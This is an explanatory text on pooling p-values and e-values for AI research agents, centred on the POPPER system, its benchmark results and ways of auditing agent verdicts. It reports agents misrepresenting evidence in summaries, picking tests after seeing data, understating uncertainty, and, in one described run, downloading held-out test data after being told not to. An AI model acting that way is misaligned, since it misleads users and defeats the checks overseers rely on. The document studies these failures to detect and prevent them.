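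*Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Pawel, Roos and Held, 2025) describes two trials of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, taken in 28-day cycles, for a chronic lung disease called bronchiectasis. The first found almost no benefit (p = 0.457) and the second found a clear benefit (p = 0.00064). Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0027. Drug regulators usually require two trials that are each significant at a one-sided 0.025, and the drug fails that rule. The results differ because Fisher's method tests for an effect in at least one trial, while the regulators' rule requires an effect in both. With 14-day cycles, the first trial showed the clearer benefit, which makes it harder to believe that the drug simply suited one trial's patients better.

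A flaw in a single study can also produce a significant pooled result. *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) compares two hypothetical sets of five tests. In the first, one p-value is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the others are between 0.4 and 0.7. In the second, all five are between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶. Both Fisher's and Stouffer's methods rate the first set as stronger evidence, although a technical fault in one study could explain its extreme p-value. *A Two-Step Test to Identify Zero-Inflated Biomarkers in Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (Xi and Wang, 2025) recommends reporting the separate p-values beside the combined one, so that readers can see when one test dominates.

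McKenzie and Brennan illustrate the same danger with invented data on whether women are more satisfied with midwife-led maternity care. Fisher's method gives p < 0.001 for 13 studies, but 0.31 for the three with a low risk of bias. In their sample write-up, they say the second result "suggested there was no effect", although they warn in the same chapter against drawing that conclusion from a few small studies.

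### When the headline hypothesis doesn't follow

Suppose an agent tests three predictions of the hypothesis that a gene regulates an inflammation pathway:

| Prediction | p-value |
|---|---|
| The gene's activity correlates with the pathway's | 0.0001 |
| Switching the gene off reduces the pathway's activity | 0.40 |
| People with a more active version of the gene have a more active pathway | 0.55 |

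Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0015, and the agent reports that the gene regulates the pathway. But the pooled result shows only that at least one of the three null hypotheses is false. The most likely one is the hypothesis that the gene and the pathway are uncorrelated. Immune cells could produce a correlation by making both more active, even if the gene doesn't regulate the pathway. The other two tests could have distinguished regulation from this explanation, but neither found convincing evidence of regulation.

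*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) states that if the main null hypothesis is true, every null hypothesis an agent tests must also be true. The agent here broke this condition because its main null hypothesis, "the gene does not regulate the pathway", can be true even when a null hypothesis it tested, "there is no correlation", is false.

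### Requiring every essential prediction to hold

A stricter rule is to count the hypothesis as supported only if every essential prediction passes its own test. The p-value for the whole set is then the largest of the separate ones, here 0.55. The agent doesn't need to correct for running three tests, because each extra test is another way for the hypothesis to fail. The rule also works when the tests are correlated. The agent has to list the essential predictions before it sees any results, or it can decide afterward that the ones that failed weren't essential.

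This rule would be wrong for the supplement, where all five datasets test the same prediction. Even if the supplement works, some of the datasets could easily show no significant effect. An agent should pool repeated tests of the same prediction, then require each different prediction to hold.

Wang and Owen study a compromise that requires an effect in at least r of n studies. The agent discards the r − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. To test for an effect in at least two of datasets A to D, it drops A's p-value of 0.08 and applies Fisher's method to the other three, which gives a combined p-value of 0.095. With E included, the combined p-value is 0.19. So even the four favourable results don't establish that the supplement worked in more than one dataset.

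### Combining effect sizes instead

A p-value of 0.08 can come from a large effect in a small study or a tiny effect in a huge one, and pooling p-values doesn't distinguish the two cases. McKenzie and Brennan therefore prefer a meta-analysis of effect sizes whenever the studies report an effect and its standard error. Such a meta-analysis averages the effects, giving more weight to more precise studies.

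Suppose each supplement study estimated the change in blood pressure with a standard error of 2 mmHg. The p-values would then correspond to reductions of 2.8, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.0 mmHg in datasets A to D and a rise of 2.1 mmHg in E. The average is a reduction of 1.3 mmHg, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.5 to a reduction of 3.0. The one-sided p-value is 0.075, the same as Stouffer's, because a simple meta-analysis is Stouffer's method with weights based on the standard errors. But the interval also shows that the supplement may have no effect and is unlikely to have a large one.

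Effect sizes also let us check whether E really disagrees with the other datasets. The standard measure, Cochran's Q, adds up the squared distances of the results from their average, in units of the standard error. Here Q is 3.98, and chance alone would give 4 on average. The five results therefore differ about as much as five studies of the same effect would, so a low dose isn't needed to explain E's result. With only five studies, though, the check could easily miss a real difference.

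A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies by assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues recommend prediction intervals to show how much the effects vary.

### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Studies report comparable effects and standard errors | Meta-analysis of effect sizes | Needs fuller data |
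| Only p-values; a similar effect expected in every study | Stouffer's, weighted by sample size | Can miss an effect found in only one study |
| Only p-values; the effect may exist in only some studies | Fisher's | Less power than Stouffer's if every study has the same effect |
| Correlated tests, correlation known | Brown's or corrected Stouffer's | Loses power if the correlation is set too high |
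| Correlated tests, raw data available | Shuffling | Many extra runs |
| Correlated tests, correlation unknown | Smallest p-value times the number of tests (Bonferroni) | Ignores all but the best result |
| Only directions known | Counting directions | Ignores the strength of each result |
| Effect must appear in several studies | At least r of n | Less power as r rises |
| Several different essential predictions | Every test must pass | Needs high power in each test |

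Being cautious when combining results reduces power, sometimes by a lot. Suppose five independent studies each have 30% power to detect a real effect of the same size, and the agent uses a 5% threshold.

| Method | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| Stouffer's | 81% |
| Counting directions | 49% |
| Smallest p-value times five | 45% |
| Stouffer's, corrected for a correlation of 0.6 that doesn't exist | 30% |
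| Every test must be significant | 0.2% |

If the correlation of 0.6 were real, the corrected method would detect the effect 39% of the time. Most of the drop from 81% would then come from the overlap itself, and the agent could recover that power only by finding more independent data. Requiring every test to pass is practical only when each test has high power. For three independent predictions, each test needs about 93% power to give an 80% chance that all three pass.

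All of these formulas assume that the agent decided how many tests to run before seeing any results. Huang and colleagues note that Fisher's and Brown's methods can't guarantee their false-positive rate if the agent checks the combined p-value after each test and stops once it is significant. An agent that works this way needs a different measure of evidence, such as the e-value.

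## Testing in sequence with a fixed error rate: the POPPER system

A research agent rarely decides in advance how many tests to run. It looks at each result, chooses the next test, and stops when it is satisfied. Suppose the supplement agent applies Fisher's method after every dataset. After dataset A the p-value is 0.08, so it continues. After dataset B the combined p-value is 0.047, so it stops without opening dataset E and reports that the supplement works.

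If the supplement does nothing, an agent that checks Fisher's p-value after each of five independent tests will still see it fall below 0.05 at some point about 12% of the time. The rate keeps rising with more tests, and an agent with no limit on the number of tests would eventually get a significant result for any hypothesis. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) lists this as a limitation of p-values and uses e-values for sequential testing.

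### Why the agent can check a running product at any time

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an e-value to the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis.

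An agent that runs several tests stakes everything it has on each one, so its money after t tests is the product of the e-values:

E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ

If the null hypothesis is true, none of these bets is favourable, so the average of E can't rise above $1 whichever test the agent chooses next. Stopping doesn't help either, because an agent that stops only keeps what it has. Suppose it stops as soon as it holds $20. If that happened in more than 5% of cases, the average would exceed $1 (5% of $20), which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%.

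The general rule is to report support only when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The threshold is 20 for α = 0.05 and 10 for α = 0.10.

The argument requires every bet to be fair given what the agent already knows. An agent that has seen the data for its next test can pick a test that it knows will succeed, so the limit on the false-positive rate no longer holds.

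### Converting a p-value

A simple formula turns any valid p-value into an e-value:

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1

With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p.

| p-value | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value | 50 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product. A single test can reach 20 only with a p-value of about 0.0006 or less. A smaller κ gives more weight to tiny p-values and less to moderate ones.

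Sellke used this same curve to model the p-values of real effects, so the e-value is the likelihood ratio for an effect whose p-values follow that curve. Sellke's upper limit comes from choosing the best-fitting curve after the p-value is known, and it isn't an e-value because its average under the null hypothesis is infinite.

### How POPPER runs a test

Huang and colleagues released POPPER in February 2025 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists test a theory by trying to refute it. Here the system tries to refute the null hypothesis, for example that a gene does not regulate a certain protein. Each round has up to six steps:

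1. **Design.** One agent proposes a test and states its null hypothesis. It sees the earlier p-values and a description of each data table, with column names and an example row, but not the rest of the data.
2. **Relevance check.** A language model scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1.0, and the system discards proposals with low scores.
3. **Execution.** A second agent writes and runs the code, then returns one p-value.
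4. **Conversion.** The system turns the p-value into an e-value.
5. **Multiplication.** It multiplies the e-value into the running product.
6. **Decision.** It reports support if the product has reached 1/α. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed maximum.

Huang and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is at most α under three assumptions:

- **Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is also true.
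- **Valid e-values.** Each e-value averages at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given all the data used before it. The training of the agents must also be independent of the data.
- **Stopping.** The decision to stop depends only on data the agents have already used.

The system meets the third assumption by design. In the talk *POPPER*, Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, explains that the second holds if the agents carry out each analysis correctly and don't reuse data. The first depends on the judgement of language models.

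### A worked example and an empty round

One hypothesis Huang and colleagues tested is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein immune cells use to signal to each other.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value (κ = 0.5) | Published product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
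| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the IL-2 pathway? | none | none | none |
| 4 | Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.78 |

The three e-values multiply to 61.5, twice the published total. Apart from rounding, the total matches only if round 3 is also included with an e-value of 0.5, which corresponds to p = 1. But in the description of the method, the system only records a failed experiment and moves on. In another published run, though, the agent entered p = 1 for a test it couldn't perform.

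ZAP70 passes the threshold of 10 either way, but counting each empty round as an e-value of 0.5 is a good safeguard. Otherwise, an agent could look at an unfavourable result and discard it by declaring the data insufficient. Since 0.5 is the lowest possible e-value, abandoning a test can never score better than finishing it.

### The supplement example

The table applies the same formula to the five supplement datasets, with the average of the e-values for comparison.

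| After dataset | p-value | e-value | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 1.77 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.58 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.29 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.91 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The product never comes close to 20. Even with the best κ for each row, it would be less than 4. The agent can look for a sixth dataset without invalidating the first five, but that dataset would need a p-value of about 0.002 to bring the product to 20.

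Multiplying the results is invalid if the datasets share patients. In the extreme case, an agent that analysed dataset A six times and multiplied the results would reach 1.77⁶, or about 30, and report support. Averaging is valid however the tests are related, because the mean of an average is always the average of the means. Averaging the six results from A would give 1.77. An agent that averages must fix the number of tests beforehand, because otherwise it could stop when the average happens to be high.

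The verdict on the supplement should still be "undetermined", because a product of 1.8 doesn't justify concluding either "True" or "False". POPPER doesn't have that option, because the agent that writes the final summary is instructed to conclude "False" whenever the evidence falls short.

The freedom to stop at any time also reduces power. If the supplement does nothing and all five tests are valid and independent, the product reaches 20 only about 0.6% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. If the effect is real and each test has 30% power to detect it, the product reaches 20 within five tests a little over 40% of the time. Stouffer's method would detect the same effect 81% of the time, but only if the agent commits to all five tests in advance.

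### Results on three benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three benchmarks at α = 0.10, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in fields such as sociology and economics. The other two benchmarks each had 20 true hypotheses about genes that regulate an immune signal, IL-2 in one and interferon-gamma in the other. A laboratory screen that switched genes on and off in human T cells had identified these genes. The agents had to test the hypotheses with existing data instead, in 22 tables with about 85 million rows.

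The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data. They allowed up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene benchmarks. The table gives the average of five runs.

| | False positives: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon | Power: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74% | 80% | 65% |
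| No relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| Model estimates the likelihood ratio | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43% | 19% | 36% |
| Coding agent with no statistical rule (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 1% | 2% |

On the IL-2 benchmark, a "supported" verdict from POPPER has a likelihood ratio of about 7 (58/8.2). The ratio is 3.0 for Fisher's method and 2.6 for POPPER without the relevance check.

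In the version in the fourth row, a language model judged how probable the data were under each hypothesis, and the error rate ranged from 1.6% to 18%. Likelihood ratios that an agent estimates by judgement can therefore be unreliable. Jin reports that models were good at obtaining valid p-values but not at producing e-values directly.

The choice of model mattered even more than these variations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER labeled 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses as supported, and 84% of the true ones. The formula and threshold were the same, so the errors must have come from the tests. With OpenAI's o1, the false-positive rate on that benchmark was 3.1%, but POPPER found only 34% of the real effects.

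### How well the experiments show error control

Huang and colleagues count a method as controlling its errors if 10% lies within one standard deviation of its measured error rate. This criterion is lenient and favours methods whose results vary widely, since a method that averaged 19% would pass if its runs varied enough. POPPER passes on DiscoveryBench with a rate of 10.3%, although Huang and colleagues describe it as staying below 10% on every benchmark. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had rates above 14% on DiscoveryBench and fail even this criterion, yet Huang and colleagues describe both as having reasonable error control.

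Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The IL-2 rate of 8.2% had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2–14%.

The measured rates are more informative when compared with the rates expected from tests that meet the assumptions. The expected rates below are for independent tests with valid p-values, with the combined evidence checked after each test.

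| Rule | Most tests allowed | Expected false positives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-value product | 3 | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| E-value product | 5 | 1.8% | 8.2% and 8.5% |
| Fisher's method | 3 | 18% | 31.1% |
| Fisher's method | 5 | 22% | 26.4% and 17.3% |

Repeated checking alone would explain much of the error rate with Fisher's method, but it can't explain POPPER's rate, which is at least four times what the formula should produce. Most of POPPER's false positives must therefore come from invalid p-values, reused data or tests that don't follow from the hypothesis. The total stayed near 10% because the e-values are conservative enough to leave room for these errors. With Haiku, there were too many errors to keep the total that low.

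### Correct verdicts from invalid tests

Three runs that Huang and colleagues published, two of them in full, show how the assumptions fail. In one, o1 tested whether the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2, and correctly concluded that it does. All four of its tests used the activity of the two genes in the same table of human tissues:

| Test | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the genes | 0.031 | 2.8 |
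| Whether both are active in the same tissues | 0.183 | 1.2 |
| Correlation after adjusting for a third gene | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| Correlation compared with that of random genes | 0.056 | 2.1 |

The product is 20.9, well past the threshold of 10, but the average is only 2.3. The design agent considered redundancy each time and approved the tests because they used different methods, but all four depend on the same measurements. In the last test, about 1 in 18 random genes correlated with IL-2 at least as strongly as GRAP2 did, which also shows how weak the evidence was.

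In the second run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested the gene LCP2, also a true case. The first test gave p = 1 because the agent saw only the start and end of a long list of genes and wrongly concluded that LCP2 was missing from the data. In the second, the agent found no binding between LCP2 and proteins linked to IL-2, which again gave p = 1. In the third, it found a p-value of 0.00007 and correctly multiplied it by the number of traits in the table, 1,414, to get 0.094. The product of the three e-values was 0.41.

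The fourth test was whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. It gave p = 0.00008, which multiplied the product by 56, to 22.7. But a gene can be active in immune tissues for many reasons without regulating IL-2, so this test breaks the implication assumption. In the run on the gene RAB39A, the design agent rejected a test of the same kind for that reason. The LCP2 agent had also printed all 54 tissues, sorted by LCP2 activity, before choosing three to count as immune. The three it chose ranked first, second and fourth. Blood, spleen and lymphocytes are a natural group, but the p-value is valid only if the agent would have chosen them without seeing the list.

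In its final summary of that run, the agent described a "strong correlation" in the first test and "significant physical interactions" in the second. Both tests had p = 1, and the first had never run. The e-values determine the verdict, but the agent can still falsely report converging evidence in its summary.

The RAB39A run ended in a false positive. The design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead tested whether the variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself, in a type of white blood cell that may not produce IL-2. This test gave a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, and the product rose to about a million.

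A user can limit such damage by capping each e-value, for example at 4, so that no single test can reach the threshold. The guarantee still holds because lowering an e-value can't raise its average. With this cap, RAB39A would have reached 4.3 and LCP2 only 1.6. The cap also makes strong, valid results count for less.

### What the error analysis and relevance check miss

Huang and colleagues collected 128 runs with wrong conclusions and used o1 to classify the causes. In a human check of 30 labels, 93.3% matched the human judgment.

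| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted p-value | 35.9% |
| Test too weak or poorly chosen | 28.1% |
| Test doesn't follow from the hypothesis | 17.2% |
| Test carried out incorrectly | 8.6% |
| Relevant data not found | 7.0% |

They found one case of invented content and no p-hacking. The analysis covered only wrong conclusions, so it excluded cases like GRAP2 and LCP2, where invalid tests led to the right answer. Those cases count towards POPPER's power, so its power with valid tests alone is probably lower than 58–64%.

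The relevance check is meant to enforce the implication assumption, but its scoring guide rewards strong evidence, a link to the mechanism and predictive value. A test can score well on all three even when its null hypothesis could be false while the main null hypothesis is true. The LCP2 tissue test, for example, scored 0.8. When three of the researchers rated 90 proposals with the same guide, they judged 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the model. Their scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.55. A better check would ask the model how the test could succeed if the hypothesis were false, and reject the test if the model finds a plausible way.

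### What shuffled columns can't show

Tests on shuffled data can detect faulty code, misread p-values and searches for a significant result, but not confounding. Here, shuffling removes the correlations that immune cells create between genes, so the measured error rates of 8–10% don't include errors from confounding, the most likely kind in this area of biology.

A better test would leave the data unshuffled and take its false hypotheses from genes that the laboratory screen found to have no effect on IL-2. It would also show whether the model's training affects the results. A model trained on papers about these public databases may be able to predict which tests will succeed, which would violate the assumption that its training is independent of the data. Shuffling hides this problem because what the model learned no longer matches the data.

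### Human experts and newer models

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who had or were working towards advanced degrees each tested two IL-2 hypotheses using the same data. Across the 18 tasks, POPPER and the experts each found six of the nine real effects, and their false positives differed by one case (one in nine against two in nine). POPPER worked 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many tests. The speed advantage is clear, but nine false hypotheses are too few to compare error rates, because one false positive in nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to 48%.

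Neither an independent replication of these results nor the second version of POPPER that Jin mentioned in April 2025 seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) presents POPPER as evidence that agents can try to refute claims as well as defend them, but notes that the system worked only with existing databases. New laboratory experiments would avoid the problem of reused data.

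Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably write fewer faulty tests, but they may still fail to produce valid p-values. GPT-5.4 often missed the reference p-value on the hard tasks that Miao and colleagues set in 2026. More recent agents also still make semantic errors. In one round described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an agent classified all genes with names beginning "CD" as paralogs (copies of one ancestral gene). A separate auditing agent exposed this error, which had compromised the round's conclusion.

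Huang, Jin and colleagues released the *POPPER* code in 2025 with an option to shuffle the data. Users can therefore measure a current model's false-positive rate before relying on it, though only for the kinds of error that shuffled data can reveal.

### Testing many hypotheses

A 10% false-positive rate means that POPPER supports at most 10% of the false hypotheses it tests, but the share of its "supported" verdicts that are wrong can be higher. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case of a user who submits only false hypotheses. POPPER would support up to 10% of them, and all of those verdicts would be wrong.

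The strictest remedy is to divide α by the number of hypotheses. For 20 hypotheses and α = 0.10, each product would have to reach 200. A milder one is to control the false discovery rate, which Sargsyan's error budget also limits. The e-BH procedure does this with e-values. It ranks K hypotheses by their final e-values and reports the top k, where k is the largest number for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (k × α)

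Suppose an agent tests ten hypotheses with α = 0.10 and gets e-values of 120, 60, 40 and 12 for four of them and below 5 for the other six. The thresholds for the first four are 100, 50, 33 and 25, so the agent reports the first three as findings. The fourth would have passed if it had been the only hypothesis tested, because the threshold would then have been 10.

The proof uses the fact that every reported hypothesis has an e-value of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. Each true null hypothesis that the agent reports adds 1/k to the share of false findings, so this share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all true null hypotheses. There are at most K such e-values, each averaging at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. Averages add up the same way whether or not the hypotheses are related, so e-BH works under any dependence between them. However,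 e-BH doesn't correct an invalid e-value, so the RAB39A result would still pass.

Huang and colleagues suggested e-BH for POPPER but didn't test it. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, have since used it with agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of generative models, such as how often an image model draws an orange cat when asked for a cat in a kitchen. Without error control, 40–95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false. Retesting each pattern on new outputs and applying e-BH reduced the share of false patterns to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

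Some of that loss comes from having to set K in advance, because too high a guess raises every threshold. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. To prevent the agent from adjusting that number to suit its results, DISCO shows it only the broad range that each running product falls in. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis once its product or its number of tests reaches a preset limit. It found more true patterns than the other methods that offer the same guarantee.

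These experiments avoid two of POPPER's main difficulties. Each test uses new outputs from the model, so the agent doesn't reuse data. The hypothesis is also a direct statement about how often something happens, so nobody has to judge whether the test follows from it.

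## Checking a verdict from outside the agent

An agent may give a user a verdict without a registered test or a record of likelihood ratios. The user can still check the verdict without trusting the agent's account of its own work, by comparing the claim with what chance would produce, measuring the agent's error rates, testing the claim on new evidence and checking the report against the log.

### Comparing the claim with chance

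In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited hypotheses that Kosmos proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis, then repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos named. The share of random choices that did at least as well as Kosmos's choice serves as a p-value.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well |
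|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns another group up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
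| The same signature, on a second measure | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Four cell lines were too few to test the first claim. There are 24 ways to rank four values, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative, which is almost exactly the percentage for random genes. Even a perfect correlation would have had a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Nusrat and Nusrat call the claim refuted, but "undetermined" would be more accurate, because failing a test that can't reach significance is almost no evidence either way.

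The 12-gene signature had an ordinary p-value of 0.007, but more than a third of random 12-gene signatures had a hazard ratio at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast tumour cells divide, so many random sets can also predict recurrence. The signature did better on concordance, which is the share of patient pairs ranked in the right order (guessing gives 0.5). Concordance is probably the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. A random signature whose score barely varies between patients can therefore have a large hazard ratio, and Nusrat and Nusrat describe no rescaling to prevent this.

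CDO1 is the strongest of the claims. In the audit, 39 of 10,000 random genes did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.0039. But the audit used the same data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos picked CDO1 by searching that data for high correlations, it would have found a gene this good even in noise. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data, and that their method treats genes as interchangeable although genes in one pathway tend to rise and fall together.

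The user could make a similar comparison for the supplement by rerunning the five analyses on every other product in the datasets that has no known effect on blood pressure. If 20 out of 100 such products have results at least as strong, the supplement's results are unremarkable. People who take other supplements may also exercise more, so this comparison can expose some confounding that ordinary shuffling can't.

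### Measuring the agent on null data

To measure the agent's false-positive rate, the user runs it on many null datasets with the same prompt and tools. An agent with a true rate of 5% would produce no false positives in 59 runs only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If the agent produces none in 59 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is therefore about 5%.

Demanding a perfect score is harsh on good agents. One with a true rate of 1% would fail 45% of the time. Allowing a few errors over more runs is fairer and gives the same bound:

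| False positives allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The user has to choose a row before starting the runs, because adding runs until the agent passes would invalidate the bound. Each run also needs its own null dataset, because the agent would encounter the same chance patterns in all 59 runs if they shared one.

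For the supplement, the user would shuffle the labels that say who took it. A patient who appears in both A and B should get the same new label in both, to preserve the overlap between the datasets. If the datasets record exercise, the user can shuffle labels only among people who exercise about equally. The people labelled as taking the supplement will then still exercise more than the others, although the label has no effect on blood pressure. An agent that fails to adjust for exercise will tend to report a false effect, so this version tests for a mistake that full shuffling would miss. It works only for recorded confounders.

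Null data can also help check a single conclusion. Rewolinski and colleagues ran their agent 100 times on each of 11 real datasets and 100 times on shuffled versions. They varied details that shouldn't matter, such as column names or a leading sentence in the prompt. A "yes" passed if the average answer on the real data was clearly above 50 out of 100 and the answers overlapped little with those on shuffled data.

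Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. On the remaining one, about student–teacher ratios, the agent leaned towards "yes" with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave for noise. At least one run gave a "yes" on each of the 11 datasets, so a user who ran the agent once could have received an unsupported conclusion on any of the six that failed at least one check. Most classifications settled within five runs, but three needed far more.

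An agent that passes these checks consistently answers "yes" on the data and doesn't do so on noise, but the effect may still not be real. Running the agent more times makes its average answer more precise but doesn't add participants to the data.

### Planting effects of a known size

An agent that never reports support would pass every test on null data, and Sol came close to never reporting support under the 5% rule in Liu's experiment. The user therefore also needs data with a planted effect. In the supplement example, the user could shuffle the labels, subtract 3 mmHg from the blood pressure of everyone labelled as taking the supplement, and count how often the agent reports support.

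The planted effect should be the smallest one that matters. Rewolinski and colleagues also used a trivial signal, 1% of the variance, as their null data. Two of the five conclusions that had passed both checks then failed, because the agent tended to answer "yes" to the trivial signal too.

Particle physicists routinely test an analysis by injecting a known signal. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents. An agent writes an analysis program using one public simulated dataset. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on 10 to 40 sealed datasets with different hidden values. In one, the Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV, so a program that just returns the published value of 125 GeV fails. A sealed dataset may also contain no signal.

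Novák and colleagues check the stated uncertainties as well as the estimates. They divide each error by the program's stated standard error and square the result, which should average 1. The agents' uncertainties were too small far more often than too large. An agent that reports half the true standard error raises the false-positive rate of a one-sided 5% test to about 21%.

Results also varied a lot between sessions. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% of the expert score and reached 89% in its best session, so one good session does not reliably predict the next.

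Running a frozen program tests the agent's code but not how the agent chose its analysis. Valid programs can produce false positives if the agent picks them after seeing the results, as with GPT-6-Luna. The user has to rerun the whole agent to learn the error rate of a verdict.

### Evidence the agent could not adapt to

Error rates describe the agent in general. To test a particular claim, the user needs evidence that played no part in producing it.

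*Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an outside check can change a verdict. The study tested a program that designs RNA molecules to fold into 60 target shapes called pseudoknots, in which paired sections cross. The program revised its designs using feedback from a folding predictor, pKiss, and 43 eventually passed. Only 2 of those 43 also passed a second predictor, ProbKnot, and only 1 design passed all three predictors in the study.

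ProbKnot is very strict and recovered only 3 of 80 natural pseudoknots in a separate check, so that drop alone doesn't prove that the designs were bad. A comparison with DesiRNA, an existing design tool that optimises a different quantity, is better evidence. DesiRNA solved the same 43 targets by pKiss's standard, and ProbKnot confirmed 26 of its designs, compared with 2 of the first program's. ProbKnot was equally strict with both sets, so strictness can't explain the gap, and the first program had fitted its designs to pKiss's errors.

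The three predictors share assumptions about the energy of folding, and two of them agree closely, so even a unanimous result is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Nobody made the molecules in a laboratory and measured them directly, which would have been a different method and a much stronger test.

Chen and colleagues sealed each design by recording a digital fingerprint of it before they ran the held-out predictor. Sealing prevents anyone from using the held-out predictor to pick the designs that happen to pass, which would hide overfitting to the predictor the program can see. The program can still overfit to that visible predictor.

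Telling an agent not to look at held-out data isn't enough to stop it. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a run in which the agent downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark after being told not to. The researchers restored a checkpoint from before the download, blocked the relevant addresses and reran the later rounds. They dropped Kosmos from the comparison because it had also retrieved benchmark answers from the internet.

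Holding data back reduces power. If a full dataset gives 80% power, half of it gives about 55% and a quarter about 34%. A new dataset avoids this loss but may have to be large. The average effect in the five supplement datasets is small. If those datasets are all the same size, a sixth would need about 15 times as many participants as each of them to detect that effect with 80% power. Such a study would provide more evidence than the other five combined. On the most favourable reading, those five raise a 10% prior to 24%. A significant result in the sixth would raise it to about 83%, and a non-significant one would lower it to about 6%.

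### Checking the report against the full record

A report can also misstate what the agent found. The *DiscoveryAgent* paper altered 25 of 50 claims from a project's final report to make the results look better, then asked an auditing agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered claims. It repeated this with five different sets of alterations.

The auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full project record, but only 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor found with the share of its accusations that were correct. It would have scored 0.67 by accusing all 50 claims, so with only the report, it must have missed most of the alterations. Reviewers who see only a paper also miss selective reporting because they don't have the full record.

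The record has to be easy to search as well as complete. Auditors did worse on records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent. In one altered Kosmos claim, the report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file for the true figure.

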